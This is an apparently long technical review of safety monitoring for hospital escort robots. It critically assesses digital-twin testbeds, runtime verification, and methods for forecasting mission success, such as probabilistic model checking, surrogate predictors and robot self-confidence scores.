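Bersani and colleagues turn their definition of explanation into a requirement, written as a triple ⟨X, G, C⟩. X is the outcome to explain, G is the group of people who need the explanation, and C is the set of factors that this group can interpret.

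| | Doctor | System administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (X) | Patient's expected maximum fatigue | Probability of completing the mission in time |
| Factors (C) | Characteristics of the patient, doctor and robot | The same, plus the controller's settings |
| Decision it could support | Walking more slowly with the patient | Changing the distance or fatigue limits |

A designer who writes the triple down has to settle these matters before choosing an explanation technique. The triple also affects the forecast, because in the group's design C determines which factors the predictor learns from. The doctor's triple leaves out the fatigue limit at which the controller tells the patient to rest, although few things affect peak fatigue more directly. If the administrator raised that limit from 60% to 80%, none of the doctor's predictor's inputs would reflect the change, and its forecasts could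 be too low from then on. A safer design would give the predictor every relevant factor and limit only what the doctor sees.

The triple also doesn't separate factors people can understand from those they can change. A doctor understands a patient's age but can't change it. A designer could mark the changeable factors within C so that the explanation can put them first.

### Real robots, virtual patients

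The accuracy of a probability computed for an assumed patient depends on how well the assumption matches the real one. In the study of human errors, an inattentive patient cut the success rate from about 80% to about 55%. Choosing the wrong profile would shift the estimate by about 25 percentage points, five times the usual simulation error of 5 points. If the staff think the two profiles are equally likely, the average is 67.5%, but showing them both figures would be more honest.

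Lestingi and colleagues tested their model in 337 runs with a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a university building in Milan. The people were virtual, but an experimenter could make them act erratically by pressing keys. In two of the three test missions, a person and the robot went from an office to a cupboard. The largest gap between the predicted and observed success rates was 6.7 percentage points (43.3% against 50%). In the third mission, the robot started with an almost flat battery. The model predicted certain failure, and all 107 runs failed.

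These results are good evidence for the models of the robot, its battery and the messages between components, but little evidence about patients, because the team generated the virtual people's behaviour from the same automata it was testing. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments with real people. Bersani and colleagues refer readers to this work for the model's accuracy against "a real-world deployment", but that phrase applies only to the robot and the building.

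The hospital mission had only five runs on the real robot. Three finished within 350 seconds, and the predicted probability of doing so was 0.71. Five runs are too few to check that prediction closely, because three successes out of five are compatible with any true probability from about 15% to 95%.

The earlier *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021) reversed the arrangement by having real users interact with a simulated robot in a virtual scene. The team described its model of people as an "underapproximation" of real behaviour, meaning that people do things the model leaves out. Neither study had a real patient interact with a real robot.

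The model is more reliable for comparing plans than for predicting the exact probability of success. Lestingi and colleagues tried taking the patient straight to the examination room instead of stopping in the waiting room. The patient's expected maximum fatigue fell from 0.27 to 0.10, and the time limit needed for a success probability above 90% fell from 400 to 300 seconds. The new plan would probably be better under almost any assumption about fatigue, because the patient walks less, although it requires a free examination room. The 0.71 probability of finishing within 350 seconds depends on the assumed speeds, fatigue rates and obedience all being about right.

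Before a monitor shows such a percentage to a doctor, its builders should replace those assumptions with measurements from the ward. The group has already done the equivalent for the battery, fitting the charge curves to three full cycles of discharging and recharging and then checking them against a fourth. The largest difference was 0.54%. A model of patients likewise needs to be fitted to data from some patients and checked against data from others.

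## Building a simulation or digital-twin testbed

Measurements from the ward would make the modelled patient more realistic, but developers also need to test the monitor on missions that go wrong. They can't make patients faint on purpose, and waiting for enough real failures could take years. A testbed lets them produce such missions in software, or with a real robot and simulated people.

### Simulator, shadow and twin

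Baidya, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Twin in Safety-Critical Robotics Applications*, call existing definitions of "digital twin" incomplete and sometimes ambiguous. For a monitor, the direction of data flow matters most. An offline simulator has no connection to a running robot. A digital shadow receives live data from the robot but sends nothing back. A digital twin receives live data and sends back data that can change what the robot does.

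An offline simulator is enough for creating rare failures and for producing the labelled runs that a surrogate predictor learns from.

With a shadow, the simulation can start from the mission's current state. Suppose the patient has sat down after 400 seconds and the battery is at 11.6 volts. The monitor can copy this state into the simulator and test what-if questions, such as whether the mission would still finish on time if a nurse brought a wheelchair, but someone then has to act on the result.

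A twin can change the robot's behaviour directly. *Edge-assisted Collaborative Digital Twin for Safety-Critical Robotics in Industrial IoT* (2022) proposes one for a robot arm. When a nearby computer detects something uncertain, the twin plans a new motion and sends it to the arm once it is safe. The arm waits in the meantime, which is acceptable because a delay doesn't make its task fail. The ward robot has a time limit, so every wait would reduce its chance of success.

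In the CSI:Cobot project, Douthwaite and colleagues (2021) developed a modular digital twinning framework for the safety assurance of collaborative robots. It can combine offline models, shadows and twins in one scene, and the team used it to test a safety controller for a manufacturing process. A testbed for a ward could similarly combine a twin of the robot, a shadow of the patient and a simulated doctor. The patient can only have a shadow because software can prompt a patient to stop but can't make them stop.

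### From sensor reading to verdict

In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024) linked a twin-based monitor to a TurtleBot3, the same type of small wheeled robot that the Milan group used. The twin runs in the cloud because the robot's onboard computer has little spare capacity.

The team considered two sources of uncertainty. Dust and noise can corrupt the readings of the robot's lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 360 directions. Mud, sand or a slippery floor can make the robot travel more slowly than its wheels turn.

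The monitor has three rules. The first is B ≤ L, where B is the robot's stopping distance and L is the shortest lidar reading within 30 degrees of straight ahead. The second is e − a < δ, where e is the speed expected from the wheels' rotation, a is the robot's actual speed over the floor, and δ is the largest acceptable difference. The third compares each lidar reading with its two neighbours to detect specks of dust.

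The published formula for the third rule flags any reading much longer than at least one neighbour, so the edge of every real obstacle would trigger it. The accompanying text describes a faulty reading as one that differs sharply from both neighbours, and anyone rebuilding the monitor should follow that description. Even that version assumes that no real obstacle appears in only one reading. At 3 metres, readings one degree apart are about 5 centimetres apart, so the monitor might misclassify the pole of a drip stand as dust.

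Betzer and colleagues wrote the rules in TeSSLa, a language for describing streams of time-stamped events, whose compiler turns the rules into a monitor. In a test of the second rule, the expected speed at one moment was 5 and the actual speed was 2. The difference of 3 exceeded the limit of 2, so the monitor added the difference to the expected speed and proposed 8.

In the full design, the robot reads its sensors and computes a command. Before carrying it out, the robot sends the readings, both speeds and the command to the twin over MQTT, a protocol in which programs post messages under named topics and other programs subscribe to those topics. A program called Telegraf passes the messages to the TeSSLa monitor and posts the monitor's result under another topic, which the robot subscribes to. If the monitor approves the command, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes new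 readings and computes another command. The published configuration sends these messages through a public test server, which a hospital would have to replace with a private one.

The experiment tested only the speed rule from this design, rewritten in Python, and the monitor adjusted the robot's speed as well as checking it. The original rule adds the full difference between the intended and actual speeds to the intended speed, while the Python version adds half, up to the robot's maximum of 0.22 metres per second. If the robot should be moving at 0.10 metres per second but manages only 0.02, the new command is 0.14. Rewriting a monitor like this means that tests of the original no longer cover the program that runs. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for human-robot assembly, avoids this problem by running the same definitions that its machine-checked proofs cover, but it has not yet been deployed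 on a physical robot.

The team also needed a reliable way to measure the robot's actual speed. The common mapping program gmapping relies partly on wheel rotation, so it reported movement when the wheels were slipping and the robot was standing still. A monitor that gets its evidence from the wheels can't detect that they are slipping, so the team switched to Hector, which uses only the lidar.

In the trial, the robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath. Without the monitor, it got stuck on the first bump after about 100 seconds, came free at about 250 seconds and then got stuck for good. With the monitor, it had cleared that bump by about 125 seconds and got past two more. The mean squared difference between the expected and actual speeds fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010, or 41%. The abstract presents this as a 41% reduction in the difference itself, but the typical difference, found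 by taking square roots, fell from 0.041 to 0.032 metres per second, or 23%. Betzer and colleagues report one run with the monitor and one without, so some of the improvement may be due to luck in how the robot met the bumps.

The correction would be risky in a ward. A robot whose wheel is pressing against a patient's foot also moves more slowly than its wheels should be moving it, and this monitor would respond by driving the wheels harder. Developers could discover this safely by putting a simulated foot in the robot's path.

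### Trying things out before the robot does

Operators of the disaster-response robot CENTAURO can test a plan on its digital twin during a mission. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot as a 92-kilogram machine with two arms and four legs that end in wheels. The operators watch the twin from a separate room. It is a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, which software builds from joint positions, laser scans and camera images. When the operators are unsure what to do, they freeze the robot, disconnect the twin from it and steer the twin instead.

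They used this mode to try several ways of crossing a 50-centimetre gap. The real crossing took 3 minutes 26 seconds, not counting the virtual attempts, which the team demonstrated separately. The trial shows that operators can use the mode, but not whether it saves time or prevents falls. The mode also depends on the rubble staying still. A patient walking at 40 centimetres per second could be 12 metres away after an operator spends 30 seconds testing options, so a twin used on a ward would have to keep updating people's positions while operators tested a plan.

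In another task, CENTAURO lost its balance while climbing stairs autonomously. The planner's model of the robot had the wrong centre of mass because it left out recent hardware changes, including the battery. Keeping the model's joint positions up to date does not correct for an added battery.

The European Space Agency's robotic digital twin, ROBDT, is designed to update its models during a mission. *ROBDT Executive Summary Report* (Kapellos, 2022) describes a demonstration based on one day of the ExoMars mission, in which a rover drives to a rock outcrop, drills for a sample and sends back images. One learned model estimates the pull of the wheels and the power they use on different terrain. Another estimates how long the motor electronics take to warm up. Engineers can retrain both on data from the rover. With better estimates of time and power, the planner can leave a smaller margin for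 delays. A ward's digital twin could similarly update its estimate of a patient's walking speed after the first escort. This would give the Milan group's model a record of the individual patient's behaviour so far, which it lacks.

The rover doesn't report which task it is carrying out, so ROBDT's monitor tracks every state that fits the readings. If the rover's heading estimate changes before the warm-up finishes, the monitor reports that a task may have run out of order. A diagnosis program then looks for a common cause. For example, if three subsystems that depend on the same motors fail together, a motor fault is the most likely explanation. If each subsystem had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Kapellos reports that the planner quickly produced valid plans but gives no accuracy figures for the predictions or diagnoses.

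A testbed can also train the people who will work with the robot. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (O'Keefe, McCutchan and colleagues, 2025), 24 volunteers steered a small rover through a virtual-reality headset and straightened a misaligned antenna, as an operator might on the Moon. Everyone had up to ten minutes to get used to the controls, and half also practiced the task once with a virtual rover. That half took 28% less time on the real task and tipped the antenna into an unrecoverable position 85% less often. The other half had no practice run, so the study can't show whether virtual practice is as good as practice on the real rover. The team calls the virtual rover a digital twin but describes no live link between it and the real one, so it is an offline simulator in the sense used here. A hospital could likewise train nurses to respond to warnings before paying for a live connection.

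A live connection between a digital twin and its robots can be hard to maintain. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which one operator used a twin interface to direct a mixed group of robots in a mock-up of a nuclear facility in Cumbria. Two wheeled robots mapped the rooms, a drone found a leaking drum, and another robot examined the puddle with radar and radiation sensors. A four-legged robot then collected a gamma sensor from a robot arm and held it at different heights. The radar distinguished the puddle, a solution of Epsom salts, from plain water and dry floor. The team simulated the gamma readings for safety, so the exercise tested how well the robots worked together but not how well they measured radiation.

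Mitchell and colleagues describe the data exchange as near real time in one passage, but in another they report that wireless constraints meant data reached the twin only after the mission, too late for a forecast to be useful. Poor communication also sometimes interfered with starting the robots' missions. Hospitals have lifts and shielded X-ray rooms, so a ward robot is likely to lose its connection too.

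### Learned twins in RoboSAPIENS

RoboSAPIENS, a European project on robots that adapt their own behaviour, tests its methods on four industrial cases. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, a robot that takes laptops apart for refurbishment and has to deal with tight or damaged screws. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes another, a fleet of mobile robots that adjust their routes around moving obstacles.

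*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes learned twins for two of the cases, an office robot and a ferry. Each twin is a neural network that predicts the next stretch of movement and then reconstructs its own prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests that the situation is unlike the training data. This check doesn't need the real outcome, so it can give a warning before the predicted movement happens. The software also repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions vary widely, it marks the result as uncertain.

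Each alarm comes with the three quantities that the network reconstructed worst, such as the ferry's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. An engineer can see from these where the prediction looks strange, but not why. The method scored up to 0.98 for the ferry and 0.96 for the office robot, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

The team created the unfamiliar situations by adding wind, waves and currents in a ship simulator and noise to the office robot's position data. The scores therefore measure how well the method detects those disturbances, not how it would respond to a patient who turns round and heads for the exit. The method also classed every office result as "confident", with 49% normal and 51% abnormal, which Isaku and colleagues see as a possible sign of overconfidence.

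### One handover, tested three ways

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, compared a formal model, a simulation and physical experiments on the same task. In corroborative verification, developers look for a mistake in the models, the requirements or the tools when the methods disagree.

The task was a handover by BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body. The robot picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

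In the first formal model, the handover succeeded with probability 0.999995. The model assumed that the person always did everything correctly and that each of the three sensors had a 95% chance of registering this. A single check of all three sensors would succeed with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. But the modelled robot could keep checking until it timed out after 100 seconds, and sensor errors were independent between checks. The chance of six failed checks in a row is below one in 100,000, so almost every handover succeeded. The model also left out the chance of the robot dropping the object.

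In the simulation, 80 out of 100 handovers succeeded, and the main problem was dropped objects. The team then tested the real hand by itself, and it dropped the object only three times in 100 attempts, so the simulation had greatly overestimated the drop rate. Finally, ten volunteers each took the object from the real robot ten times, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of their hand three times.

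The team used these results to revise both models. In the simulator, it replaced default physical values with more realistic ones, let the simulated people pull more gently, and added errors in tracking the object. In the formal model, the measured sensor error rates made almost no difference at first, because the robot could keep trying. Those rates were per handover, so the team limited each sensor to one reading per handover. The estimate fell to 0.900, then to 0.882 once the model included drops, and to 0.880 with a rare software crash.

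| Method | First result | Main weakness | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 99.9995% | Repeated independent checks and no drops | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | Far too many drops and no realistic sensor errors | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Physical experiments | 88% (88 of 100) | Ten trained volunteers, all trying to succeed | Not repeated |

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final formal result is the product of four success rates:

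0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the model is supposed to corroborate, and the team also tuned the simulator to those handovers. Even if every trial was independent, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%. The disagreements in the first round were more informative because they revealed the missing drops and the unrealistic sensor errors.

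The simulation also revealed the software crash, which occurred once in 500 runs. If it happens equally often on the real robot, there would be only an 18% chance of seeing it in 100 handovers. The 500 simulated runs would take less than ten hours on one computer.

### Checking that a testbed is good enough

Developers first have to set the model's parameters so that it reproduces measurements of the real system, a step called parameter identification. Matching one measurement is not enough. In the lunar study, O'Keefe and colleagues adjusted their virtual rover until it completed a set of movements in roughly the same time as the real one. Over 10 feet, the average times differed by only about 1%. But the virtual rover took 10% longer than the real one to make a quarter turn and 16% less time to make a full turn. No single change to its turning speed could correct both errors, so the model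 of turning must be wrong in some way.

The next check is to compare the simulator with real runs that the developers did not use for tuning. Webster and colleagues, for example, could have tuned their models on five volunteers and tested them on the other five. The comparison should include the causes of failure as well as the overall success rate. The success rate in their first simulator was only eight percentage points below the real one, but the simulator produced far too many dropped objects and missed the sensor errors that caused most of the real failures. A monitor trained on it might have forecast success fairly well but given people the wrong reason for most failures.

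Developers also need to check which human behaviour the testbed covers. *User-Friendly Safety Monitoring System for Manufacturing Cobots* (2023) names modelling people as one of the challenges in building a safety twin. In the handover experiments, every volunteer was ready to take the object, so the experiments didn't test whether the robot would hold on to it if the person wasn't ready. The simulation didn't test this either. It recorded the person as unready in 53 runs, but only because a sensor failed to register that the simulated person was ready. The simulated person also never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so the simulation could not test the speed limit that applies at that distance. The physical experiments tested that limit in 90 runs.

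A simple table of behaviours and tests would reveal such gaps. For the ward, it should include a patient who faints, one who walks off with a visitor and one who leans on the robot for support. The Milan group's model can't represent leaning, because it treats people and robots as points.

The test must also assess the person's behaviour independently of the robot's sensors. In Webster and colleagues' simulation, a person counted as ready only when the sensors registered it, and the robot handed over the object in all 446 such cases. In the experiments, where people judged readiness by watching, the robot failed to hand over the object in 10 of 98 cases. The simulated test could not detect sensor errors because it relied on the same sensors to determine when the robot should hand over the object.

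Mutation analysis can show whether a set of tests is demanding enough. Developers deliberately introduce faults and count how many the tests catch, an approach that *UAMTERS* (2026) applies to robot software with learned components. The same idea could work for the simulated patient. If removing fainting from the model doesn't change any test result, the tests don't cover fainting.

The last check is synchronisation delay, the time by which the twin lags behind the real system. Betzer and colleagues list reducing it as future work. Their braking rule, B ≤ L, assumes that the twin's information is current. If the information is d seconds old, the robot moves at speed v and a person may be approaching at speed w, a safer rule is

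B + (v + w)d ≤ L

With the ward robot moving at 0.26 metres per second and a person walking at 1 metre per second, a half-second delay adds 63 centimetres to the required distance. The same delay hardly affects a forecast of whether a 500-second mission will finish on time.

To measure the delay, the robot can send a time-stamped message and record when the twin's reply arrives. Taking both times from the robot's clock avoids errors from clocks that disagree. Developers should measure the delay along the whole route, including the lift, and report the longest delays as well as the average. They also need to decide what the robot does when no reply comes. Stopping is usually sensible in an open corridor, but a robot that stops in a doorway could block a nurse trying to reach the patient.

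## Forecasting the outcome while the mission runs

The monitor has to turn live readings into a probability that the mission will succeed. Researchers have described four ways of doing this in enough detail for others to build them. The methods' accuracy figures are hard to compare because some teams checked forecasts against finished missions and others only against a slower calculation with the same model.

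### Solving a probabilistic model live

In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues forecast whether a group of simulated drones will deliver all its parcels. An operator watches the drones on a map and can change their number. The simulator reports the drones' positions, their battery levels and the parcels still waiting. A program builds a model from this report, runs it through the model checker PRISM and shows the operator the probability of success, coloured from green (high) to red (low).

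The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each possible change between them. A change with rate λ happens within t seconds with probability 1 − e^(−λt), if no other change happens first. At a rate of 0.1 per second, the probability is 63% within 10 seconds. Gu and colleagues divide the area around the drones' hub into seven ring-shaped regions. A drone's state consists mainly of its region and its battery level (high, mid, low or critical). From each region, the drone can move to the next, drop a battery level or suffer a failure such as a collision.

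A small example with made-up rates and no battery shows how the calculation works. Suppose a drone has to cross three regions. In each one, it moves on at a rate of 0.1 per second and fails at a rate of 0.001 per second. The probability that it moves on before it fails is the first rate divided by the sum of the two, so the chance of crossing all three regions is

(0.1 / 0.101)³ ≈ 0.971

Drones fail independently in this model, so four of them all complete such a trip with probability 0.971⁴, or about 0.89.

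For a single delivery, the full model has only 71 to 113 states. The team solved it exactly in advance and stored the answers in a table. A forecast for the whole mission has to combine the states of all the drones with the list of undelivered parcels, and the model then grows very quickly. These are the sizes for five parcels in the nearest region:

| Drones | States in the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
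| 2 | 79,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 270 million |
| 5 | 12 billion |

An exact solution took almost three days with four drones, and the computer ran out of memory with five. Adding parcels increased the computation far less than adding drones. With one drone, going from five parcels to nine raised the number of states from 1,070 to 1,550.

For live forecasts, the team therefore switched to statistical model checking, which took less than a second with four drones. The team repeated the estimate 100 times for each group of one to four drones, and the worst result was within 2% of the exact answer. For larger groups, there is no exact answer to check against.

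The sampled and exact answers come from the same model, so the 2% difference between them doesn't show whether missions with a 90% forecast succeed 90% of the time. The forecast's accuracy also depends on the rates, which the team took from the simulator, and on the model's assumptions. For example, the assumption that drones are independent of each other is doubtful outdoors, where one gust can hit them all.

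The Markov chain also handles time limits poorly. In this kind of model, a drone is equally likely to leave a region in the next second however long it has been there, so crossing times vary much more than they would for a drone flying at a steady speed. If each region takes exactly 10 seconds, the drone crosses three in 30 seconds and always meets a 40-second limit. With the same average times, the chain gives only a 76% chance of meeting that limit, even with no failures. Modellers can make the times more regular by splitting each region into several steps, but this adds states. A ward forecast with a time limit would need this correction.

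The Milan group's hospital model also relies on sampling, but a single estimate takes many minutes. The drone model is probably faster because each run jumps between a few discrete states, whereas the hospital simulation follows continuous equations for fatigue and battery charge. A coarse chain for the ward, in which the patient is walking, resting or in need of help, might be fast enough to run during the mission, and it would be fairly small with only one robot and two people.

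Gu and colleagues also used the same model for what-if questions, calculating how the chance of success changes with more drones, with recharging switched off, or with faster drones that use more battery. They have not yet tested whether operators make better decisions with this information.

### Learning the answers in advance

With a surrogate predictor, the slow computation can be done in the days before the mission. Bersani and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of factors for the hospital mission and ran statistical model checking on each. They labelled a combination a success if its estimated probability of finishing on time was above a threshold. Then they trained five types of predictor on 100 to 800 combinations and tested them on 200 others.

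Accuracy levelled off at about 600 training combinations, which took 6.5 days to label on a four-core computer. The paper reports about 10 minutes per combination, but 6.5 days divided by 600 is nearly 16 minutes, which is the safer estimate for planning a similar project. Training and testing a predictor took less than 3 seconds, so a single forecast during the mission takes a small fraction of that.

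The best predictor of mission success, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, reached a median area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. The curve plots, for every possible alarm threshold, the share of successes predicted correctly against the share of failures wrongly predicted as successes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

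An AUC of 0.96 therefore means that the predictor ranks combinations very well. The scores may still be poor probabilities, because halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged. A hospital also cannot work out from the AUC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it chooses.

Even a perfect predictor of these labels couldn't identify which individual missions will fail, because the labels record only whether a combination's chance of success exceeds the threshold.

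For the patient's maximum fatigue, the best predictor had a median squared error of 0.01. The square root is 0.1, so a typical forecast was off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fresh patient from an exhausted one, but not for a decision that depends on a difference of a few points.

The training data are also sparse. The patient and the doctor each have three possible attitudes, three states of health and two age groups, which makes 324 combinations for the pair. Six hundred training examples provide fewer than two for each combination, even before counting variation in speed, battery charge or controller settings. The predictor therefore relies on similar combinations leading to similar results. The team also sampled all values evenly, so it used as much computing time on brisk young patients as on slow elderly ones. A hospital could make better use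 of the same 6.5 days by sampling the kinds of patients it admits.

The most serious limitation for a running mission is that the factors include walking speed, battery charge and the time limit, but not which services are complete, how much time has passed or how tired the patient already is. If the robot has finished three services and the patient is close to exhaustion, feeding the latest readings into this predictor yields a forecast for a whole new mission with those readings, but the staff want to know about the last walk. A developer could fix this by adding progress and current fatigue as factors and starting some of the training simulations partway through a mission. Each added factor needs more simulations, and at 16 minutes each, another 600 would take 6.5 days.

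### Simulating the rest of the mission

Rollouts avoid this problem because each one starts from the current state, but their results are difficult to summarise. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* offers one way to do so in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework in which a robot rates its own competence on five factors: its interpretation of the user's intentions, the accuracy of its model, the quality of its planning method, the outcomes it expects and its record on similar tasks. The article develops formulas for the quality of the planning method and for the expected outcomes. The expected-outcomes factor is a forecast.

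The robot simulates the task many times and gives each run a value, such as the number of seconds to spare at the end. The user sets the lowest acceptable value. U is the average amount by which runs exceed it, counting unacceptable runs as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting acceptable runs as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

(U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1 for no confidence to 1 for full confidence, and it is easy to misread as a probability. Suppose half the simulated ward missions finish 200 seconds early and half finish 40 seconds late. Then U is 100, L is 20 and the score is 0.67, although the chance of success is only 50%. If instead nine runs in ten finish 10 seconds early and one finishes 300 seconds late, U is 9, L is 30 and the score is −0.54, although the chance of success is 90%.

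The article acknowledges that very different mixtures of gains and losses can produce the same score. The score includes their size by design, because people weighing a risk care how much they might lose as well as how often. For tasks where only success or failure matters, the article suggests subtracting the probability of failure from the probability of success, so a 90% chance of success scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

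Generalized outcome assessment, a later extension, ranks outcomes by class. A hospital could rank "robot stranded" as 1, "late" as 2 and "on time" as 3, with 3 as the lowest acceptable class. Each on-time run counts as a gain of 1, each late run as a loss of 1 and each stranded run as a loss of 2. If the probabilities are 80% on time, 15% late and 5% stranded, the gains are 0.80 and the losses are 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, for a score of 0.52. This suits the ward better than a success rate alone because a stranded robot causes more trouble than a late one, and the score gives it more weight.

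The article tests the basic score on a simulated delivery vehicle that must cross a road network before a pursuer catches it. In one set of 10,000 runs, the vehicle reached its goal slightly less often than the pursuer caught it, and the score was negative. The vehicle was already following the best plan for its model, so the low score reflected a hard task. In three other networks, with 1,000 runs each, the score rose as the number of escape routes increased. The score responded sensibly to difficulty in these tests, but every outcome came from the model itself.

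People also need the score expressed in words they can use. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations before each navigation task and reported its confidence to participants as one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". "Very good" began at 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. A later system from the same line of research uses the same five grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and also starts "very good" at 0.75, which by direct conversion is only 0.5 on the older scale. Staff who move from one robot to another could therefore hear the same words for different levels of confidence.

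### Deciding when to simulate again

A forecast made before the mission becomes outdated when something unexpected happens, but constantly rerunning the simulation wastes computing power. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a compromise for a small wheeled robot crossing a laboratory. Before setting off, the robot simulates the trip ten times and stores its predicted position for each moment. During the trip, it checks once a second how surprising its actual position is, given those predictions.

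The robot compares its actual position with the predicted one using the surprise index, the total probability of all positions less likely than the observed one. The index is 1 when the robot is exactly where the model predicts and approaches 0 as the gap widens. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the index is 0.32 for a robot 1 metre from the predicted position and just under 0.05 for one 2 metres from it. The robot calculates the index for each coordinate and takes the lowest. If this falls below a set threshold, the robot runs ten new simulations that start from its current position and include any obstacles it has detected, then reports a new score.

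One check takes 0.003 seconds on average, while one round of simulation takes 46 seconds. The team tried seven thresholds over 140 simulated trips in which the robot met rough ground and then a wall, neither of which was in its model. Higher thresholds triggered more simulations, which took more time but reduced the error. The team measured error by comparing occasional reassessment with reassessment at every time step, so the results don't show how often either would predict the real outcome correctly.

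Ten simulations is also a very small sample. If the true chance of success is 80%, all ten will succeed in about 11% of assessments, and the robot will then report complete confidence.

In these simulated trips, the robot had 60 seconds to drive, not counting time spent on assessment. A single 46-second assessment would otherwise have used up most of the limit. In each of ten live demonstrations, the robot had 100 seconds for driving and assessment together. Each time, a cardboard box blocked the path and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot round the box, and it reassessed its confidence as "very good" and reached the goal. The supervisor was the article's first author, and a printed marker made the box easy for the camera to identify. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but a nurse supervising the robot around an unmarked obstacle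 would be a harder test.

On a ward, a 46-second wait is tolerable for a mission of several minutes, but the choice of what to check matters more. The laboratory robot checked only its own position. If the patient sat down and the ward robot stopped to wait, a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a reassessment only once the robot was almost 2 metres behind its predicted position. That would take about 7.5 seconds if the model predicted movement at top speed. A patient who was tiring but still keeping up would not trigger a reassessment. A ward version should therefore also check the patient's speed and distance from the robot against the model.

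### Turning broken assumptions into a probability

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) correct the planner's estimate of the time remaining according to how well the robot's design assumptions hold. The designer writes two kinds of check. An alignment check tests one assumption, for example that the camera image is up to date, that nothing else in the scene is moving, or that the robot drives straight. A progress check measures something broader, such as average speed or the share of the distance covered, and can catch problems that nobody thought to list.

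The alignment results are noisy, so the software smooths them by giving the newest reading a weight of 70% and the previous smoothed value 30%. It then searches records of earlier runs for moments when the checks gave similar results. For each of these, it calculates the ratio η between the time the robot really needed from then on and the time the planner had predicted. If t seconds have passed in the current mission and the planner expects C more, each similar moment gives an estimated finishing time of

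t + C × η

The closest matches get the most weight, and the forecast is the total weight of the matches whose projected finish is within the limit. Suppose 200 seconds have passed on the ward, the planner expects another 200, and the limit is 500. Four earlier moments have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the expected 200 seconds by each ratio and adding the 200 already passed gives finish times of 420, 460, 480 and 560 seconds. Only the last is too late, so the forecast is a 90% chance of success.

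Cao and colleagues compared their forecasts with how each run ended in two simulated navigation tasks and a task in which a real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. In the first navigation task, the team disturbed the camera and the wheels by varying amounts over 41 runs in each of four mazes. The more assumptions the robot broke per second, the longer it took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. By halfway through the allowed time, the forecasts separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. They did so much earlier for the first navigation task and the robot arm, because an overhead camera made it possible to check most assumptions from the start.

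Alignment checks gave useful forecasts sooner than progress checks and reacted faster to sudden changes. When the team added camera noise after 60 seconds of normal driving, the alignment-based forecast fell at once, while the progress-based forecast stayed high for a long time because the robot had done so well until then.

The method failed in conditions its records did not cover. In one run, the team damaged the simulated robot's steering so badly that it drove in circles. The checks detected the problem, but the software kept predicting success for some time because the records contained only milder steering faults, many of which the robot had overcome. A ward system with records only of patients who pause briefly could make the same mistake with a patient who has collapsed.

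In another test, a person spent the first 60 seconds moving each block away as the robot arm reached for it. The alignment checks missed this and kept predicting success, partly because the check for moving objects malfunctioned and partly because the earlier runs included no such interference. The progress checks showed after 30 to 40 seconds that the robot was making no progress, and the forecast fell. Then the person stopped interfering, and the robot finished in time.

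The alignment forecast matched the final result, but only by luck. The lower forecast would have been right if the person had continued. Neither predictor modelled when the person might stop, and the same uncertainty will affect any forecast about a patient who is refusing to walk. A monitor could report the chance of success both if the patient starts walking again now and if they refuse for another two minutes, so a nurse could see how much persuading the patient would help.

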